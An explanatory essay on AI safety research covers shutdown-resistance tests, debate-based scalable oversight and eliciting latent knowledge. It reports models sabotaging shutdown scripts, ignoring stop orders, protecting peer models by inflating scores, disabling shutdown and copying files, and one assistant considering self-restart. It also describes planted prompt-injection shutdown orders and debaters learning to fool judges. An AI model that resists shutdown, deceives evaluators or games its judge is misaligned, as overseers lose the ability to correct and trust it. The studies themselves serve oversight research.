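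Language models eventually gained the missing ability, and the tests followed quickly. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and by early July researchers had published a detailed account of o3 disabling a shutdown script. One of them later recalled that this was about the second thing they had tried. Several other models available that summer never resisted in the same test, so the weaker models of a year or two earlier would probably have almost always complied.

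### Maths questions and a shutdown script

Researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave a model a series of simple maths questions, which it collected one at a time by typing a command. After a few questions, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. The model could request the next question and lose the chance to finish, or it could tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. In the first experiments, which included no instruction about shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

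*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports the full study, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown, and some did so in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

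The rates depended heavily on wording. In the early experiments, stronger and clearer instructions to allow shutdown reduced the sabotage but often did not end it. Telling the models that they would never run again increased it. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, also made the models less likely to obey. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, because OpenAI says it trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'.

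Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might simply be confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next question at once, so looking around the file system first counted as a failure. With no advance warning, Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When the prompt told it in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84 percent. When the prompt also said that this instruction took precedence over all others, compliance reached 100 percent, and it stayed there when the message added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini's files would be wiped.

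The same wording removed the behaviour in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. A model with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent could still show no failures in 1,000 runs, and the DeepMind team warned that resistance might return in a modified environment. The team had also written its prompt after reading how Gemini failed in the original environment, and Palisade found that a similar instruction did not eliminate sabotage in every model.

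The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that the models had a drive to survive, and they agree with Nanda that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. That is close to the original theory. Russell's coffee-fetching machine resists being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task, even if it has no fear of death. DeepMind also found that these models will abandon the task when told clearly that the order to shut down takes priority.

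How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can give that order in every situation where it matters. One critic replied to the DeepMind team that preventing shutdown is only one of many unwanted actions that help with almost any goal, and that nobody can rule them all out in a prompt. The DeepMind researchers accept that developers cannot foresee everything, but they think the danger is accidents caused by unclear instructions, and they see little evidence here of a model pursuing its own goals. Results from the maths task cannot show which view is right, because small changes of wording affect them more than any mild preference for survival would.

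The exchange also shows how much easier criticism becomes when researchers share their materials. The DeepMind team began before Palisade had released its code, so they had to rebuild the environment from published transcripts and check that it produced similar behaviour. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week course project run by the training organization BlueDot downloaded the code and worked on it around a full-time job. In 100 runs on o4-mini, the participant found sabotage in about 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 22), compared with Palisade's 23.4 percent (20.9 to 26.1). In another 100 runs, with prompts modelled on DeepMind's, the participant found no sabotage. The study was small, with one model and 200 runs, but it reproduced both sides' findings in a week.

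### Shutdown requests in recorded sessions

A single maths task is weak evidence of how a model behaves during ordinary work, and a model may recognize a famous test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns almost any record of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test. The tool cuts the record off at a chosen point, adds a request to stop, and asks the model being tested to respond as if it had been doing the work itself. Because the model need not have produced the original record, researchers can turn a new collection of sessions into new tests with little extra work.

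Each shutdown request carries a digital signature, and the agent's instructions identify the operator it should trust. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the signature. If it asks, a separate program reports whether the request is genuine, and the agent then decides again. The researchers count postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

They tested seven models from seven companies on 50 sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). They inserted six versions of the request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 evaluations. Average non-compliance was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 11.7 percent of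 the requests on Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three sources.

Agents that carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine accounted for 60.8 percent of the non-compliance on SWE-chat. Many said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95 percent of its token budget (its allowance of text) and must stop, but it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other cases look more like mistakes. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers classified, the agent agreed to stop immediately but chose the option for postponing. Excluding those responses would reduce the SWE-chat non-compliance rate to roughly 1.1 percent.

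Recorded conversations also make the test harder to spot. The researchers asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.975 for Terminal-Bench, 0.788 for SWE-chat and 0.807 for transcripts of genuine use. These two models could hardly tell the SWE-chat tests from real work, although the models being tested might have been better at it.

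The tool covers only part of the 2015 list, even though Thornley is one of its builders. It checks whether an agent stops when told to, but Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of sending the order would get a perfect score. Palisade's experiment comes closer to testing for this kind of interference, because it gives the model a chance to interfere before shutdown.

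### Whose order is it?

The builders first ran the six requests without the signature check, so the order arrived as plain text that anyone could have written. Average non-compliance in those runs was about 6.6 percent on SWE-bench and 17.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, far above the rates with the check. In 77 percent of the failures, the agent kept working without mentioning the order.

A model that ignores an unsigned order may be resisting shutdown, or it may be treating the order as a possible trick. Attackers can hide instructions in a file or web page that an AI agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. So the researchers also planted one of their shutdown requests, worded as an emergency halt from a human overseer, inside data files, code and database results in the Terminal-Bench tasks. The correct response to the planted request was to ignore it and keep working.

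| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Disobeyed real requests, with signature check | Disobeyed real requests, without check | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
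| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to stop for planted ones. DeepSeek is a partial exception, with fairly low rates of both kinds of failure. The evidence is limited, since each model saw only 32 planted requests, all with the same wording. Still, the models responded differently depending on where the message came from. They stopped for 29 percent of the planted requests (64 of 224), but obeyed the same message 96.9 percent of the time when it arrived as a real order.

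Without the check, Fable 5 and Qwen both often ignored real orders and almost never obeyed planted ones. With it, Fable 5 obeyed every real order on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that its earlier disobedience was mostly caution. Qwen still ignored more than a tenth of them. Its most common stated reason was also suspicion, but it seldom used the check, which could have shown whether an order was real.

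The five requirements of 2015 don't cover impostors. In that model, the programmers control the button, and the agent can see with certainty whether they have pressed it. A tool for measuring obedience exposed the separate problem of how an agent can tell whose order it is obeying. An agent that anyone can halt with a line in a spreadsheet would satisfy the first requirement and still be easy to sabotage. Building infrastructure led to a discovery in this case, but probably one that others would soon have made. Security researchers had studied prompt injection for years, and somebody would have tried it with a shutdown order.

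### Who else was building tests

Biyani and colleagues cite ten studies of shutdown resistance and related failures in current models, the earliest from December 2024. No two share an author. Palisade and two of the other groups published in June and July 2025. A team at Anthropic reported that its test models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, and Akshat Naik and colleagues built a broader set of tests for misbehaving agents. Experiments like these take weeks or months to prepare, so each group had probably begun before it could read the others' results. If Palisade had worked on something else that spring, another group would have published a comparable test within months.

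Simple tests now take almost no effort to write. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), shutdown avoidance is one item in a list of behaviours, and an AI judge grades it using a single paragraph of instructions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses different prompts and conflicting grading instructions. Under the first paper's instructions, a model fails if it argues against retiring some other AI tool by citing the risks of the transition. The second paper's instructions cover only the model's attitude to its own shutdown, but count asking for a backup copy as resistance. Rates from the two papers cannot be compared. Neither can Palisade's and DeepMind's, since a model that looked around before complying passed one of their tests and failed the other. A common test is harder to replace than any single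 result because it is useful only if many groups adopt it.

Some tests found behaviour that nobody had reported before. In March 2026, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of what they call peer preservation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the design. A model at a fictional company had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompt contained no instruction to protect the other model. All seven models tested did so at least some of the time, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its files to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the other model had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse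 the job.

Unclear priorities are a less convincing explanation here than in the maths task, because Song says the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task. The cause is still unknown, but Song's team suggest role-play, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm, among other possibilities. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), thinks the safer reading is that models are "just doing weird things" that deserve more study. The 2015 list would not have led anyone to this test, because its fourth requirement covers assistants and successors that an agent builds, but not a peer agent it has been asked to assess.

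Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford later ran a similar experiment. They told agents to oversee another system and switch it off if necessary, and the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). The experiment came half a year after the California study and may be a follow-up to it, so it is weak evidence of how long the discovery would otherwise have taken.

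AI companies can also come across such behaviour without a test. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal AI research assistant had read in a staff chat that a system update would shut it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) that the model considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption, asked for a missing access key and moved itself to the new system. An OpenAI safety researcher said this was not misalignment, but that a model preparing for its own shutdown could make other failures more serious. Neither Palisade's script nor ShutdownMod would have recorded the episode, because the model made its plans before anyone told it to stop.

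## Judging work one cannot check: debate and its tests

An off switch is only useful if somebody can tell when to use it. When an AI system writes a long computer program or a research paper, the people in charge may be unable to tell whether it is sound. If they train the system on their approval, it will learn to produce whatever looks right to them, including work with errors they cannot see. Scalable oversight is the problem of judging an AI system's work correctly when the judge cannot check it directly.

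### How the problem got its name

In blog posts from the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, asked which methods of controlling AI were "scalable", meaning they would keep working as the systems became more capable. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay from the same discussion, gives the example of an AI that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. An overseer who knows less than the AI will sometimes reward the wrong box.

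*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the problem its present name, "scalable oversight", though the abstract uses "scalable supervision". Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. By that measure, sweeping the mess under a rug scores as well as cleaning it up.

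Christiano was one of the paper's six authors, and a footnote credits much of the discussion to an informal essay on Christiano's blog. Taylor and colleagues (2016) at MIRI also listed eight research topics, including "informed oversight", which meant training a system to submit, along with its work, a report that helps an overseer evaluate that work. The name "informed oversight" also came from Christiano, as the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* acknowledges. The two lists are therefore poor evidence of how soon someone else would have raised the problem.

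The 2016 statement was mainly about the time oversight takes, because a user with a few hours to spare could judge the office correctly. Anyone who trains a system on human feedback soon finds that collecting it takes a lot of people's time, and Amodei and colleagues expected solutions to be useful whether or not they helped with safety. So others would probably have stated this version within a year or two. The harder version concerns work that overseers could not judge however much time or money they had. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. Christiano's early posts pointed in this direction, and there is much less sign that anyone else was close to stating this version.

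### A game between two debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed an answer to the harder version. All three then worked at OpenAI. They suggested training AI systems to play a game:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
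5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

For example, somebody asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, and doesn't need one if both debaters are good enough, because each would have raised any stronger objection. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regarded as a question for experiments.

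They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. There is no limit on how clever the debaters can be. What H can decide then depends on how much of an argument it receives.

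| What the judge sees | Form of the question | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(*q*) | P | Is this number prime? |
| One agent's evidence | There is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) | NP | Does this puzzle have a solution? |
| A statement and a reply | There is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Is there a move that no single reply can spoil? |
| As many turns as the question needs, within a polynomial limit | There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* … | PSPACE | Who wins this game of Go, with a limit on its length, if both sides play perfectly? |

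PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper's only theorem in this part is that, for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if the debaters play perfectly. If a single expert presents evidence instead, such a judge can settle only problems in NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question that is too big to check. There are 11 primes between 1 and 32, but suppose Alice says there are 12. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

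| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 27 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 9. The judge has done five additions and checked one number. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds. If Alice had answered 11 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

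Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits for testing image recognition. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two search programs, an honest player and a liar, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

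Almost everything in the paper already existed. Ashok Chandra and colleagues had worked out in 1981 what an efficient judge can decide by watching two all-powerful opponents, and the proof of the 2018 theorem is two sentences long and relies on a textbook. MNIST dates from the 1990s. The new step was to see this old mathematics as a way to train AI systems. That step came within about two years of the problem being named and of programs learning Go by playing themselves, which is too short a gap to show that the idea was hard to reach.

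Other proposals for helping people judge work they cannot check appeared in the same year. Christiano and colleagues suggested amplification, which builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. A DeepMind group led by Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. Without the debate paper, the field would still have had a proposal to work on by the end of 2018, though it might have waited longer for one with two opponents. Samuel Bowman later led much of the experimental work, which his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes as a fork of a longer series of ideas, especially the 2018 debate paper.

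### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which of Alice's counts is wrong. The theorem assumes this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated physics problems, such as one about icebergs.

The researchers first ran into several smaller problems. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and chose one disputed claim for each new round. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this in debates between AIs, the researchers proposed saving a copy of the speaker at the time of each statement and letting the opponent question it. In theory, this cross-examination extends the problems debate can handle beyond PSPACE to a larger class called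 NEXP.

The remaining problem had no such remedy. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. Someone who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would pass every check, so 98 percent of the time the judge cannot tell the two apart. In both cases, one debater says there is probably no error, and the other says there must be one somewhere.

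The clearest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and arguing that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which, round after round, could factor the number, and much of the world's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor numbers like it. The game has the same structure as prime counting, except that Bob can't tell which statement to challenge.

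Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, someone could construct what they called an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and its form did not distinguish it from an honest argument. Honest arguments also had dozens of steps, and an error in any one of them could invalidate the conclusion. If the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can use randomness. Hearing two debaters is then hardly better than having one expert supply a proof.

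This discovery was only partly new. Barnes and Christiano say that Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier, and a complexity theorist who read the 2018 assumptions would have asked about it at once. But it took actual debates to show that the difficulty was common and that a debater could create it on purpose with a simple recipe. Few others could have found this out, because the experiment needed a web interface, paid debaters and many rounds of revised rules. The next published debates between people, in 2022, had only one or two turns, which left little room for a long misleading argument. Without this project, the field might have treated the problem as a theoretical curiosity for several more years.

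Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search or robust enough to stay correct despite a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument. Christiano later stated a worst-case version of the problem of getting a model to report the information it has.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Three years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) published the first formal response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed games in which an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The games also work for AI systems that behave partly at random, which the 2018 version could not handle.

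The honest debater escapes obfuscation because the debaters must write out the full argument in steps a person could judge, leaving no parts that nobody has worked out. For a piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. This limits the method to problems with a full argument of manageable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this is a serious restriction because an AI system may reach its answer by a short route of its own, while the version a person can follow is far too long for it to produce.

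In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) brought back splitting claims into subclaims and changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Her reward depends on how far off Bob was, so she has to know where he went wrong.

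Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same thing one level down, it is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument with a flaw that nobody can find.

An honest Alice can rely on winning if two assumptions hold, provability and stability. Provability means that she can correctly answer every subquestion her breakdown raises. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number.

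For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it. If 66 support it, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That could happen only if the typical supporting study had about a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one wrong study is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

When Alice has no stable breakdown to offer, the game rejects her claim even if it is true. The protection against false claims needs neither assumption, but it holds only on average over many questions, so it may fail on a particular one. Bob's computing effort also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

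The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and appear as authors on the July 2026 revision. Three months later, with Brown-Cohen, they published a better game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this game, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that follow from the structure of her argument. If Alice falsely says that 66 of the 99 studies support her, at least 17 of those 66 statements are lies, so Bob catches one about a quarter of the time.

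If each study in turn rests on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, a single debate finds the flaw with a probability of about 1 in 64. About 290 debates would find it with 99 percent probability, whereas checking all the evidence at the lowest level would take nearly a million checks. Unlike its predecessor, this guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers to questions. All earlier theory on debate modelled people this way, so further progress will need a richer account of how they judge.

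One reader of the 2025 version admired the formal set-up but found the title misleading, and did not think the result should change many people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because stability is a precise form of the robustness that Barnes and Christiano asked for in 2020, and the theorems cannot show how many important arguments are stable.

Irving is an author of the 2018, 2023 and 2025 papers, and Brown-Cohen of the three most recent ones, so the main line of theory depended on very few people. But it was written in the ordinary language of complexity theory, and specialists from outside the original group found a mistake, repaired it and improved on the result in little more than a year. That kind of help took much longer to arrive for the list of requirements for corrigibility. Once somebody had stated the problem of limited debaters in terms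 of complexity theory, others could probably have solved it.

### Borrowed stories for a new purpose

Experimenters had a different problem. They wanted to test ways of supervising systems more capable than people at most tasks, but no such systems existed. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning, by showing them something the judge cannot see. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed what became known as sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which a model's ability lies between ordinary people's and experts'. The ordinary people try to get expert-level work out of the model, and the experts then assess how well they did.

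Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic first tested this plan in 2022. Participants answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without help. The researchers called this method a trivial baseline. The test was mainly useful for showing that people could study the problem with existing models.

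The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. A New York University group that included Bowman had built QuALITY to test whether language models could understand long texts. Its questions were hard to answer by skimming, so a reader in a hurry was a good stand-in for an overseer who can't check everything, and nobody had to build a new dataset to study scalable oversight.

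QuALITY then became the usual material for debates. The first experiments, with one or two turns, did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let people argue at greater length about a story. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

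In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent when they answered without the story or a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

These gains came partly from hiding the story from the judge. A debater can help the judge by quoting a decisive sentence, even if the judge gets no better at assessing arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, which mostly used tasks without hidden information, found smaller and less consistent benefits. QuALITY was good enough to start the field, but it tested the judge's access to evidence more than the judge's skill in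 assessing it.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed that criticism written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Experiments on AI-assisted judgement would therefore have appeared that year even if Bowman's group had done something else, although perhaps without Cotra's clear rule for choosing the task.

### Training with debate

The early experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge decide the question at hand. The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, where a system can learn over thousands of rounds to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence so far that debate can reduce this exploitation. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right without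 seeing the answer key.

When the model only presented its solutions, it soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with the answer key. The lack of a later decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

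The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but cut short some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless designers restrict the players. Another group, led by Wells, trained debaters on easier mathematics and found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The two groups ran nearly the same experiment within months of each other, so debate training would almost certainly have had its first serious test in 2026 even without DeepMind.

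The judge in DeepMind's experiment could solve 66.7 percent of the problems itself, so it was close in ability to the model it judged. Elasky and colleagues tested wider gaps, without training. In one pairing, the debater could solve 62.5 percent of a set of visual puzzles and the judge only 12.5 percent. Adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points over consultancy. Critics helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. They helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarizing it, but with only five pairings, this pattern is still a hypothesis.

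One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which the power of debate comes from adding rounds. However, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge during training, so rebuttals may matter more when the debaters are learning to exploit the judge.

The original proposal was about human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It started below 50 percent because the experimenters had arranged for about half of the participants to hold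 a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate corrected many of these beliefs, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference to accuracy (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after).

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges would cling to their existing beliefs, and suggested using several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes in a weighted ballot, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Language models benefited less reliably. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. Style can also mislead human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that tricks such as needless jargon moved verdicts by an average of 8.6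 percentage points towards the side that used them.

The gap in ability between judge and debater will probably matter most in the end. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability and measured it in four games. Of the four, debate gave the overseer the best chance of winning at a given gap, but in every game that chance fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

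Most of these experiments again used material made for other purposes, including programming contests, visual puzzles and competition mathematics. A computer can check the answers to such tasks, so researchers can measure how often the judge is fooled. But these tasks can't show whether debate works for questions without an answer key, where developers would need it most. Carro's group had to write its own 100 paired statements to find subjects on which people held mistaken beliefs.

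It is unclear whether companies would have done this work without the safety researchers. One argument that *Safetywashing* (2024) calls dubious is that scalable oversight is just late-stage work on capabilities, since any company needs its most advanced systems to do what people want. The argument has some support. Li and colleagues mention that Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model in 2025 by having one model criticize a proof and another criticize the criticism. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Commercial interest seems to have sped up parts of the method where answers are easy to score, but to have done much less for the cases Christiano first described, in which the overseer knows less than the system and has no other way to find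 out.

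## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem stated in worst-case form

Debate relies on an opponent to point out what an AI system has omitted. A more direct approach would be to train the system to report what it knows. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. "Latent" means that the system uses the knowledge without stating it. ARC required any solution to work even in the worst case.

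### Looking for a story of failure

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the proposal. He also rejects a proposal if the resulting system couldn't compete with an unsafe one.

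In Christiano's first example, a system learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action, and picks the action whose predicted video people rate most highly. In the failure he describes, the system finds a plan to take over the cameras and make them show something pleasant but false. He thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and it only had to be plausible for him to rule out the method.

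A worst-case standard is harder to meet, but Christiano argued that it could make research easier. It often takes less time to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also work with very simple imaginary systems, because a real solution would have to handle those too. And a method that works in every case they can imagine has a good chance of working even if AI develops in an unexpected way. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent, and expected that if researchers failed, they would at least identify some simple cases that defeat every attempt.

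Many people objected that the stories were unrealistic. Some involve neural networks that simulate physics at a low level or deduce everything from a set of axioms, which no real network would learn to do. Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably do something similar as part of their computation, and that he had seen no safety method that relies on networks being messy. He did reject one story because it required a computer to simulate in detail a world containing that computer, but he kept a less extreme version.

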